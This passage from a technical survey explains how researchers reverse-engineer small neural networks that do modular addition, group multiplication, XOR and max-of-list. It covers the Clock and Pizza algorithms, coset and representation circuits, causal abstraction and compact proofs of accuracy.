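To find out what determines which method a network learns, Zhong and colleagues mixed constant and learned attention in varying proportions. As the share of learned attention rose, the learned method changed quite sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed a larger share before it changed. These results cover only networks whose embeddings passed a strict test for circles, which were about 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones. The others may still have used waves, because an embedding whose main directions each mix two frequencies would fail the test, but Zhong and colleagues left them largely unanalysed.

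### The ReLU layer as a numerical integral

Both accounts treated the ReLU layer as a black box. Nanda and colleagues described the waves that enter and leave it. Zhong and colleagues ran it on every input and confirmed that it doubles the angle. The formula $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ shows that a ReLU layer could do this, but Zhong and colleagues found more complicated versions in trained networks. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) examined the phases of the layer's neurons and worked out how it doubles the angle.

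They studied a transformer with constant attention and 512 neurons, again modulo 59. Most neurons worked almost entirely at one frequency. Apart from a factor for its size and the factor in $a-b$, a neuron with phase $\varphi$ computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos(w(a+b)/2+\varphi))$, which is a wave with its negative half cut off. It then adds this to the logit of answer $c$ with weight $\cos(wc+2\varphi)$. The phase of the output weights was almost exactly twice the phase of the input ($R^2$ above 0.99), and the phases were spread fairly evenly round the circle. Adding up many such neurons is like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one per neuron. The exact area is

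$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\right)\right)\cos(wc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi=\tfrac23\cos w(a+b-c).$$

The formula works because cutting off half of a wave adds new frequencies, including twice the original. The output weights have doubled phases, so they keep this component while the others cancel. This gives the network $\cos w(a+b)$ without multiplying its inputs.

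When Yip and colleagues ran every input, the sum over neurons differed from the integral by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. They also calculated an upper limit on this error for all $a$, $b$ and $c$ without running any inputs, using only the neurons' phases and weights. The function being integrated is never steeper than 2, so its value can't change much between a neuron's phase and the edge of its rectangle.

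The bounds were between 48% and 70%, at least ten times the measured error. Yip and colleagues count any bound under 100% as informative, and they attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding of how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel. The bound covers only this layer's arithmetic and doesn't guarantee the whole network's accuracy, but it takes less computation than enumeration. Computing it takes time proportional to the number of parameters, whereas enumeration takes 3,481 runs for $p=59$, each with about 65,000 multiplications for one of the layer's weight matrices alone, and the number of runs grows with $p^2$.

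The analysis was repeated on 151 networks with different random starts. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output. These networks had 358 frequencies in total, and the measured errors were all below 10% for 295 of them. The median bound for those 295 was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive bound.

The most surprising result from Yip and colleagues is that the Clock formula fits the logits of the network in their main analysis better than the Pizza formula does, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 against 0.86, even though the network averages its inputs. Judging this network by its logits alone would therefore identify the wrong algorithm. The Clock formula fits better because most neurons also carry a weaker wave at double their main frequency. This wave adds a term proportional to $-\cos w(a-b)\cos w(a+b-c)$ to the score of candidate $c$. For the right answer, the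 term is negative when $a=b$, where the Pizza's own factor is largest, and positive when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite, where that factor is close to zero. The total therefore depends much less on $a-b$. When they kept only the part of the logits that comes from absolute values, the Pizza formula fitted with an $R^2$ of 0.99 and the Clock with 0.85. Zhong and colleagues probably didn't see this effect when they isolated single circles, because that also removes the circle at double the frequency.

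### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two implementations of one more general algorithm, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The theorem guarantees exactly one such number for any pair of remainders, because 7 and 13 have no common factor and $7\times13=91$. We can therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately, then combining the results.

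A prime modulus such as 59 has no factors to use in this way, but waves provide something similar. One of the circles that Zhong and colleagues found has frequency 17. Adding 7 to a number moves its point around this circle by $17\times7/59$ turns, which is two full turns plus 1/59 of a turn. The numbers 3, 10, 17 and 24 are therefore neighbours on the circle, as if the network had sorted numbers by their remainder modulo 7. McCracken and colleagues call such a run of neighbours an approximate coset. Neighbours differ by 4 on the circle with frequency 44 and by 20 on the one with frequency 3.

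If the right answer is 10, it scores 1 on each of these three circles, for a total of 3. The number 17 scores 0.99 at frequency 17, but only 0.19 at frequency 44 and −0.62 at frequency 3, for a total of about 0.56. Adding the waves therefore works like a soft version of finding the number that is on every list.

This view helps to explain why transformers use so few frequencies. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed to give the right answer a clear lead grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. According to their formula, five randomly chosen frequencies at modulus 59 give the right answer a 90% chance of leading every other answer by more than a tenth of its own score. For a modulus a hundred times larger, nine are enough. In their experiments, the number of frequencies also grew roughly logarithmically. They also found, without knowing why, that networks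 like Gromov's, which learn nearly all the frequencies, learn only a handful if given an extra layer or trainable embeddings.

The theorem that connects neurons to approximate cosets holds for any neuron that computes a wave, so it is less informative than it sounds. An approximate coset can be a run of neighbours of any length, and the positive part of a wave is always such a run. McCracken and colleagues attribute the simplicity of the proof to their choice of definition. The evidence comes from their experiments, where accuracy stayed at 100% in most training settings after they replaced first-layer neurons with fitted waves. But the Clock and the Pizza also assume waves, so this result doesn't favour the coset explanation over them. Better evidence for a link with the Chinese Remainder Theorem is that networks trained modulo 66, which is not prime, tended to learn frequencies that give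 exact cosets.

### Whether the Clock occurs at all

The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem is compatible with both the Clock and the Pizza. McCracken and colleagues compare it to breadth-first search, a method of exploring a network of points, because programmers can implement that method with different data structures. On this view, the Clock and the Pizza, as described by Zhong and colleagues, are two ways of computing the waves, and the theorem describes what the waves do together.

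In December 2025, largely the same group made a stronger claim that does conflict with Zhong and colleagues. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice. For each pair $(a,b)$, they treated the inputs to the ReLUs of all neurons of one frequency as the coordinates of a point. If every neuron applies the same phase to $a$ and to $b$, these inputs depend only on the midpoint of the two embeddings, and the points fill a disc. If the two phases are unrelated, the points lie on a torus, the surface of a ring. The Clock would produce a circle, because all pairs with the same sum would land on the same point.

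They mostly found discs, with both constant and learned attention. They also downloaded two trained networks from Zhong and colleagues, one a Pizza and one a Clock. In each, two directions accounted for over 99% of the variance in the neurons of the frequency they examined, and the points formed a disc. The torus appeared in an MLP that receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. Across hundreds of trained networks, the phases were distributed almost identically for the two kinds of attention, but quite differently in that MLP.

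The same paper also contains evidence for the opposing view. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed the gradient measure on every combination of $a$, $b$ and $c$, whereas Zhong and colleagues had used a random sample of 100. The measure didn't always separate the two kinds of attention, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues classify the average difference between them as very strong. They also found that with learned attention, some neurons already receive a wave in $a+b$ before the ReLU, which is what the Clock would produce. They describe attention as a weak non-linearity that contributes slightly to producing this wave.

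These findings are compatible if both kinds of network compute mostly by averaging and learned attention adds some multiplication. The disc describes the values that the network reaches on its 3,481 possible inputs. The gradient describes how the network would respond to small changes in the embeddings that none of those inputs produces. Two networks can therefore trace nearly the same disc and still respond differently when someone alters their parts. If a faithful explanation must also predict the effects of such alterations, the difference that Zhong and colleagues measured is real. However, their case for a pure Clock now looks weak, because a distance irrelevance of 0.85 is a property of the logits, and Yip and colleagues showed that a network that averages its inputs can have Clock-like logits.

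### Groups, cosets and representations

The integers modulo $p$ form a group under addition. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements to get an element of the set. Combining with one particular element changes nothing, every element has an inverse that undoes it, and how the elements are bracketed doesn't affect the result. The order of the elements may matter, as it does for permutations.

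Three cups in positions 1, 2 and 3 can be rearranged in six ways, including leaving them in place. Let $r$ move each cup one place along, with the cup at 3 going to 1, and let $s$ swap the cups at 1 and 2. Doing $s$ and then $r$ swaps the cups at 1 and 3, while doing $r$ and then $s$ swaps those at 2 and 3.

Two of the six permutations, $s$ and the one that does nothing, leave the cup at 3 in place. They form a smaller group within the six, called a subgroup. Two other permutations send the cup at 3 to position 1, and the last two send it to position 2. These three pairs are the cosets of the subgroup. The numbers from 0 to 90 that leave the same remainder when divided by 7 also form a coset.

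A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two elements. If the corners of an equilateral triangle are labelled 1, 2 and 3, each permutation of the cups corresponds to a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a two-by-two matrix describes. The trace of a matrix, which is the sum of the numbers on its diagonal, is 2 for the permutation that does nothing, −1 for the other two rotations and 0 for the three reflections.

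### Matrices or cosets

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks combine group elements by multiplying such matrices. The network looks up $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$, the matrices of $x$ and $y$, multiplies them, and scores each candidate $z$ by the trace of $\rho(x)\rho(y)\rho(z)^{-1}$. For the right answer, this product is the matrix that changes nothing, which has the largest trace. With the three cups, the right answer scores 2 and the others score 0 or −1. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the score is $2\cos w(a+b-c)$. The Fourier solution is a special case, in which each frequency is a separate representation.

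Their main experiment used the group $S_5$, the 120 permutations of five objects. They trained a network with one hidden layer to combine any two of them, which gives 14,400 pairs. The scores from two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's logits. The sign representation is +1 for a permutation that takes an even number of swaps and −1 for one that takes an odd number. The standard representation turns each permutation into a four-by-four matrix that rearranges the corners of the triangle's four-dimensional counterpart, which has five corners at equal distances from one another. When Chughtai and colleagues replaced the logits with this two-part approximation, the loss fell by 70%. The embeddings could have varied in 120 independent directions but used only 17, which matches the 16 entries of the matrix plus the sign.

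Networks with different random starts often learned different representations. Chughtai and colleagues therefore distinguish strong universality, in which all networks learn the same features, from weak universality, in which they share only the general method. Their results support the weak form. They could read the product of the two matrices from the neurons, but they too left unexplained how the ReLU layer multiplies the matrices.

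Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and explained it differently. In their explanation, as described by Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, each neuron's input weights are nearly constant on cosets. These weights cancel when the combined permutation belongs to one particular set, such as all permutations that send 3 to 1. Otherwise the neuron fires, and its output favours all the permutations outside that set.

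This amounts to finding the answer by elimination. For the three cups, a network could have nine neurons, one for each starting position and destination. Each fires with strength 1 when the combined permutation doesn't make that move, and adds a point to every candidate that doesn't make it either. Six neurons fire for any answer, so the right candidate gets 6 points. The three candidates that send just one cup to the same place as the right answer get 4 each, and the two that send none to the same place get 3 each.

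McCracken and colleagues argue that the coset result refutes the claim that networks everywhere multiply representations. Wu and colleagues found that the neurons in all their networks had weights that were both built from a single representation and constant on cosets. They conclude instead that neither explanation accounts for how the neurons work together.

Wu and colleagues supply one, based on sets of points that the matrices only shuffle among themselves, such as the corners of the triangle. Each neuron in their circuit corresponds to a pair of corners $i$ and $j$. Suppose the network has to apply $y$ and then $x$. The neuron takes the corner to which $y$ sends $j$ and the corner that $x$ would send to $i$, and subtracts their positions along a fixed direction. If these are the same corner, the combined permutation sends $j$ to $i$, and the difference is zero. This is the coset effect,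 and the weights that produce it are entries of the representation's matrices. The total score of candidate $z$ is

$$S(z)=-\sum_{v,v'} v\cdot\rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})\,v'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big(u\cdot(v-v')\big),$$

where $v$ and $v'$ run over the corners and $u$ is the fixed direction. For the right answer, $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$ is the permutation that does nothing, so each term contains the plain product $v\cdot v'$. That product is largest when $v=v'$, but then the ReLU is zero, and the right answer escapes the largest penalties. For a wrong answer, some of those penalties count.

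This also explains why networks learn one of $S_5$'s two four-dimensional representations much more often than the other, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The more frequently learned one needs only five points, so a full circuit takes $5^2=25$ neurons. The other needs at least ten points, and so at least 100 neurons.

### Testing the explanations with accuracy bounds

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by trying to turn them into compact proofs of a network's accuracy. Their program uses an explanation to build an idealised version of a trained network and calculates how far the right answer's logit is above the others in that version. It then calculates how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones. If the gap for an input pair is larger than the possible difference, the real network must be right on that pair. The program counts only those pairs,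 so a guarantee based on a wrong explanation may be weak but is still true.

In their explanation, the score depends on the inputs only through $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, so the lead is the same for every pair, and a single run of the idealised network covers all 14,400. For a group of $n$ elements, the time for the whole calculation grows as $n^2$ (for a fixed number of neurons), while the time to run every pair grows as $n^3$. For $S_5$, the two methods took 0.75 and 2.20 seconds on average.

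Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on $S_5$. The coset explanation gave a lower bound of 0% on accuracy for every network. It doesn't specify the exact output weights or how strongly a neuron fires when the combined permutation is outside its set, and it leaves out the bias, a constant that the network adds to each logit. The program therefore had to use the worst case for each of these. They didn't get a useful bound from the representation explanation alone either. Their combined explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. The average bound over all 100 was 50.4%, because most of the remaining networks got a bound of zero or close to it.

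In some of the failures, the direction $u$ differed from neuron to neuron, so the score no longer depended only on $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$. These networks also had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training settled on an inferior solution. Other networks lacked neurons for some pairs of corners. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum in the way Yip and colleagues describe for modular addition. The 55 networks with neither problem had an average bound of 91.7%, so they account for nearly all of the guaranteed accuracy.

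But a bound of zero doesn't refute an explanation, because the bound also depends on how someone translates the explanation into a program by hand. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their coset program may have given a looser bound than necessary. However, the experiments that had supported the coset explanation were also weak evidence. Stander and colleagues had altered parts of their networks and observed the effects. When Wu and colleagues made the same alterations to a network for which they knew the coset explanation was false, the results pointed in the same direction.

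## XOR and the number of explanations that pass the same tests

Exclusive-or, or XOR, takes two bits, $a$ and $b$, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. This is addition modulo 2, and a table of four rows specifies it completely. Two circuits of logic gates can compute it in different ways. The first checks whether at least one bit is 1 ("either") and whether at most one is ("not both"), and gives 1 if both conditions hold. The second checks "$a$ but not $b$" and "$b$ but not $a$", and gives 1 if one of them holds.

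| $a$ | $b$ | XOR | Either | Not both | $a$ but not $b$ | $b$ but not $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The intermediate values show that these are different algorithms. In the first circuit, they are the same for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so after the first step you can't tell which bit was the 1. You can in the second circuit, but its intermediate values are the same for (0, 0) and (1, 1).

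A network with two neurons can follow either circuit. The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ follows the first circuit. It is the three-neuron network for modular addition with 12 replaced by 2 and without the third neuron, which is always zero here. Its first neuron is above zero when "either" holds, and its second is zero when "not both" holds. The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)+\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$ follows the second circuit, and its neurons equal that circuit's intermediate values. An algorithm is easy to read from hand-written weights, but for a trained network researchers have to rely on tests, which several explanations may pass.

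### Two ways to search, and what they found

Statisticians call a model's parameters identifiable if data could determine them uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether explanations of a network are identifiable in the same sense. They trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each on XOR. The network was small enough for them to list every candidate part of it, and they tried both usual search strategies.

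The first strategy is to find the part of the network that computes XOR and then interpret it. Researchers usually call this part a circuit, but "subnetwork" avoids confusion with logic circuits. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that computed XOR without error. For each one, they looked for ways to assign every neuron a logic gate and a cut-off that turns the neuron's value into a 0 or a 1. An assignment was consistent if applying each neuron's gate to the bits of the earlier neurons always gave that neuron's bit. The subnetworks had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

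The second strategy is to choose an algorithm and then look for neurons that hold its intermediate values. Researchers test candidate neurons with an interchange intervention. They run the network on one input, save the values of those neurons, and put them into a run on a different input. They then make the same swap in the algorithm and compare its output with the network's.

The first handwritten network passes this test for the first circuit. For example, when the input is (1, 1), replacing the second neuron's value of 1 with its value on (0, 1), which is 0, changes the network's output from 0 to 2. This counts as 1 if all outputs above ½ are read as 1. The corresponding swap in the circuit changes "not both" from false to true, so the circuit's output changes from 0 to 1. The outputs also agree for all other pairs of inputs and for swaps of the first neuron, so the interchange intervention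 accuracy is 1.

Méloux and colleagues also required a score of 1. They tried only two algorithms on their trained network and found 159 passing ways to place one or the other in it, including at least one for each algorithm. Two algorithms can both pass because each test changes only the neurons assigned to the algorithm being tested, so one placement need not contradict another.

### How different the explanations are

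For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of a single subnetwork. In half of them, one first-layer neuron computes "not both" and its neighbour computes "neither", and in the other half the two are swapped. The difference depends on the cut-off used to turn a neuron's value into true or false. The first neuron's value is highest for (0, 0), lower when one bit is 1, and lowest for (1, 1). A cut-off at −0.003 separates (1, 1) from the other inputs, so the neuron means "not both", while a cut-off at 0.321 separates (0, 0) from the others, so it means "neither". It would be more natural to say that the neuron's value falls as the number of 1s rises, but the search allowed only two values per neuron.

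Other differences are smaller. In two of the interpretations, one second-layer neuron means "the bits are equal" and the other means "not both". The output is "not equal" in one interpretation and "not both, and not equal" in the other. These gates could only give different answers if the bits were unequal and both 1, which is impossible. Few people would call these rival explanations, so 45,543 overstates the number of distinct methods. But whether a neuron represents "not both" or "neither" is a real difference, and the tests do not settle it.

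The test for subnetworks shows that a subnetwork is sufficient for XOR, but not that the full network relies on it. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a stricter test would also require a causal reason for each part left out. In their experiments, preferring the smallest subnetwork still left more than one explanation.

They repeated the searches on networks trained on various two-input gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. These medians exclude networks in which a search found no explanation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and examined only its last layers, where 3,209 subnetworks passed.

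It is less clear how serious the problem is in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that non-uniqueness persists in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but that the subnetworks are functionally interchangeable. If so, they may be several samples of one mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its subnetworks were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternatives are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low, and less common when it is high.

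Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not mind having several explanations. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that posit different entities but make the same predictions. The comparison works for XOR, which has only four inputs. For larger tasks, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that explanations that fit the observed data equally well can make different predictions on unseen data.

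### Causal abstraction and the choice of mapping

Interchange interventions are a practical test for causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network always have corresponding effects. This requires a mapping that specifies which of the network's internal values correspond to each variable.

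In the simplest mapping, each variable has its own neurons, as in the handwritten XOR networks. Trained networks often spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other information. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network trained to decide whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that both pairs contain identical objects or both contain different ones. No group of neurons held the information about whether a single pair's objects were identical. Researchers then rotated the coordinates of a hidden layer, which replaces the neurons' values with weighted sums of them, and found variables that behaved as if they held this information.

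A rotation is a linear mapping, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with unrestricted mappings, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different values in every hidden layer, so no information about the input disappears.
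- Every layer has some setting of its values that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The mapping can then work like a lookup table. The values in a layer identify the input, so they determine every variable in the algorithm. If an intervention should change the output, the mapping can send the altered variables to layer values that produce the new output. The theorem covers interventions that swap in values from other inputs, including chains of such swaps.

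The handwritten XOR networks show why the second condition matters. In the network for the first circuit, (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce identical values in both neurons, so no mapping can recover "$a$ but not $b$" from them. Trained networks rarely have such symmetrical weights. If (0, 1) and (1, 0) produced values that differed only in the sixth decimal place, a complicated enough mapping could use that difference to match the second circuit to the network, even if the difference had no effect on the network's normal output.

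Sutter and colleagues also trained mappings to test whether the problem arises in practice. On the task of matching pairs, linear mappings did much worse in the third layer of a trained network than in earlier ones, while non-linear mappings did almost perfectly in all three. Non-linear mappings also reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained networks with random weights. However, one of the three algorithms stayed near 50% with every type of mapping. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the mappings they trained, so a mapping that exists in theory may still be hard to find.

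Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one variable for the order of the names. Non-linear mappings matched this algorithm perfectly to Pythia models with random weights, at every size. These models can't do the task, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The mapping had probably learned part of the task. When they trained the mapping on some names and tested it on others, its accuracy on the test sentences was low.

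Geiger and colleagues reply that explanations should help us predict what a network will do on new inputs, which is a reason to restrict the mappings. If a child has learned to compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by the matching algorithm, we would expect the child to use the same algorithm for pairs of arrows. A mapping tailored to the original examples gives us no basis for that prediction. Geiger and colleagues accept that unrestricted mappings give a minimal definition of implementing an algorithm, but deny that every such implementation explains the network's behaviour. They also connect the theorem to an older philosophical dispute, in which Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that loose enough definitions of computation make it trivial to say that a physical system computes something.

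This reply justifies testing mappings on new inputs, but doesn't determine which mappings to allow. Linear mappings have worked well in many studies, but Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store sequences of symbols non-linearly, so allowing only linear mappings could rule out an algorithm that a network uses. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear mappings when there is reason to expect that a network stores information linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to weigh a mapping's accuracy against its complexity.

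### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

All these methods require someone to state an algorithm. Sun and Toneva ask only whether two networks share an interpretation, a property they call interpretive equivalence. They consider two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

To estimate this, they create variants of each network by altering parts outside the subnetwork responsible for the task, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. They then check whether each network's internal values are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. Closeness means how well a linear mapping turns one set of values into the other. They repeat this $n$ times, with two checks each time, and count the number $s$ of checks in which the network's own variant is closer. The score is

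$$1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|.$$

If the two networks share an interpretation, each check should be about equally likely to go either way, so $s$ is close to $n$ and the score is close to 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, $s=2n$ and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva's hand-coded sorting and counting networks differed on this scale. Sun and Toneva also applied it to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and to Pythia, using the same kind of sentence about two people. Earlier research had found that the two families use different subnetworks for this task. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters counted as equivalent, so researchers could study the smaller one and apply the result to the larger. This could help when nobody has a target algorithm, since researchers may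 be able to explain a hard network by studying an easier one, or a hand-coded one whose algorithm is known.

But we can't tell from a high score what the shared algorithm is or whether it is the intended one. Two networks that had learned the same faulty shortcut could score close to 1. Using the method also requires knowing which parts of a network are irrelevant to the task, so it depends on the search for subnetworks, which Méloux and colleagues found to have many answers. Its measure of closeness assumes that linear mappings capture the important similarities. The result also depends on the level of detail, since the four sorting methods count as different interpretations even though they all sort the list.

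## The largest number in a list, from explanation to proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed the method of compact proofs and tried it on networks that find the largest number in a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Wu and colleagues later used the method to test explanations of networks that combine permutations.

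The experiment used 151 transformers that differ only in their random seeds. Each has one attention head and no MLP, and was trained on 384,000 random lists, less than 2.5% of the $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible ones. On average, they got 99.92% of all possible lists right and about 13,000 wrong.

### Attend to larger numbers and copy them

The larger of two numbers can be written with a ReLU as $\max(a,b)=a+\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$. These networks have no ReLU, so they have to find the largest number with attention, which takes weighted averages. Gross and colleagues found that larger numbers get exponentially more weight in the average, and that attending to a number raises that number's logit.

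The network gives its answer at the last position, so the last number in the list supplies the query. The attention scores could depend on both that number and the number receiving attention. Gross and colleagues arranged the scores in a table, with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number that could receive attention. The rows were nearly identical, so the scores barely depended on the last number, and they rose steadily with the size of the number receiving attention. A singular value decomposition, which splits a table into simple patterns ordered by size, found one pattern about 620 times larger than the next. The order of the list also hardly matters, since removing the part of the scores that depends on position changed the average accuracy only from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

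Raising a number by one raised its attention score by 1.236 on average. Attention exponentiates the scores, so each unit step multiplies a number's weight by $e^{1.236}\approx3.44$. For a list $t_1,\dots,t_4$, the learned algorithm is therefore roughly

$$\text{logit}(c)\approx\frac{\sum_i 3.44^{\,t_i}\,V(t_i,c)}{\sum_i 3.44^{\,t_i}},$$

where $V(t,c)$ is the logit that answer $c$ would get if all the attention went to the number $t$. For the list 50, 47, 12, 49, the attention works out as follows.

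| Number | Weight relative to 50 | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 76.0% |
| 49 | 1/3.44 = 0.29 | 22.1% |
| 47 | 1/3.44³ = 0.025 | 1.9% |
| 12 | 1/3.44³⁸ | practically 0% |

If the network copies what it attends to, $V(t,c)$ should be highest when $c=t$. On average, it was 21.7 lower for other answers. If every other answer were exactly that much lower, 50 would beat 49 in this list by $21.7\times(0.760-0.221)$, or 11.7. In the list 50, 49, 49, 49, the three 49s together have 3/3.44, or 87%, of the weight of the 50, so 50 would win by only about 1.5, and it would lose if the factor were below 3 instead of 3.44.

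Copying doesn't work reliably for the smallest numbers. In a typical network, $V(t,c)$ was reliably highest at $c=t$ only for numbers from about 7 upwards. This causes few errors, because the smallest numbers get much attention only when every number in the list is that small, which happens in about one list in 7,000.

### A program and an argument

A compact proof of accuracy consists of a program and a mathematical argument. The program computes a lower bound on a network's accuracy from its weights, and the argument proves that this bound holds for any weights. The argument is short compared with the program's run, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

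The argument has to hold for every network with this architecture, even an untrained one, so it can't assume that the network attends to large numbers and copies them. Researchers use the interpretation only to design the program, which has to check any regularity it relies on. A wrong interpretation can therefore weaken the bound but can't make it false. This makes compact proofs useful for evaluating explanations found by other methods, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes.

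An ordinary ablation replaces the unexplained parts of a network with zeros or averages. That isn't enough for a proof, because the real values might do more damage than the replacements. The program must therefore either compute the unexplained parts exactly or assume the most damaging values possible. Gross and colleagues call the second approach pessimal ablation.

### From every list to pairs of numbers

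The brute-force strategy runs the network on all 16.8 million lists and counts the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy without any interpretation of the network, but takes about $2^{47}$ (140 trillion) operations.

The cubic strategy uses the fact that the output is a sum of two contributions, one from attention and one directly from the last number. Suppose that a list has largest number $m$, last number $q$ and two others, $x$ and $y$. For a wrong answer $c$, let $f(t)$ be the attention weight of the number $t$ times the amount by which it favours $c$ over $m$, with the direct contribution of the last number included in that amount. If position has no effect, $c$ beats $m$ exactly when

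$$f(m)+f(q)+f(x)+f(y)>0.$$

If this holds and $f(x)$ is at least as large as $f(y)$, it still holds after a second $x$ replaces $y$. A network that fails on the original list therefore also fails on a simpler list that contains either $x$ twice or $y$ twice. So if it gets both simpler lists right, it must get the original right. For the list 50, 47, 12, 49, checking 50, 47, 47, 49 and 50, 12, 12, 49 is enough.

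Position does have a small effect in the real networks, so Gross and colleagues prove a more complicated version that assumes the least favourable order and position effects. Each case then consists of a largest number, a last number, one other number and how often that other number occurs. There are about 179,000 cases, and the total grows with the cube of the number of possible values, which gives the proof its name.

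The cubic proof takes about $2^{25}$ operations, or 34 million, and guarantees an accuracy of 0.953 on average. It has about 94 times fewer cases than brute force but takes about four million times fewer operations, so most of the reduction comes from multiplying out the network's matrices once and reusing the results. The proof relies on very little of the interpretation. It works well if position matters little, even if the network attends to large numbers for some more complicated reason.

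The sub-cubic strategy can't check every combination of three numbers, so it has to use the fact that attention falls off quickly below the largest number, which means the exact values of much smaller numbers hardly matter. For each combination of largest number, last number and count of smaller numbers, the program uses a minimum gap. It assumes the worst case for all numbers at least that far below the largest, and counts every list with a smaller number closer to the largest than that as an error.

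Typical figures from the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely show why the gap is necessary. Attending to the largest number put the right answer at least 7 ahead of any other, while attending to a smaller number could favour a wrong answer by up to about 43. A number one less than the largest gets 1/3.44 of the largest number's weight, so its worst effect is $43/3.44=12.5$, which is more than 7. The worst effect falls to 1.1 for a number three less than the largest and 0.3 for a number four less. With these figures, the program can't certify the list 50, 47, 12, 49 because of the 49, although the network very probably gets it right. It could certify the list if another 12 replaced the 49.

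The gaps in this network were mostly between 1 and 5, and they excluded about 6.9% of lists. Finding good gaps can take longer than brute force, but the length of a compact proof doesn't include this search, because verifying the proof requires only the table of gaps and a quick check that they work.

The sub-cubic proof also takes the worst case of several parts separately, which can be too pessimistic. Suppose one part of a score is 0 or 10 depending on the last number, and another part is 0 or −10 in the same cases. Their sum is always 0, but the separate worst cases add up to −10. Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by moving the average effect of a shared number from one part to the other before taking the worst cases. Without this step, the average guarantee fell by half.

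| Strategy | What the program goes through | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Every list | $2^{47}$ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | Combinations of three numbers | $2^{25}$ | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | Combinations of two numbers | $2^{21}$ | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic with fully separate worst cases | Combinations of two numbers | $2^{21}$ | 0.349 |

### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

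Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 sub-cubic variants. Shorter proofs generally gave lower guarantees. They also measured how much of the network's behaviour each strategy leaves unexplained, by counting the numbers still needed to describe that behaviour if the strategy's assumptions held exactly. Brute force leaves about a billion, one for each possible answer to each list. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000 and the sub-cubic proof about 8,000.

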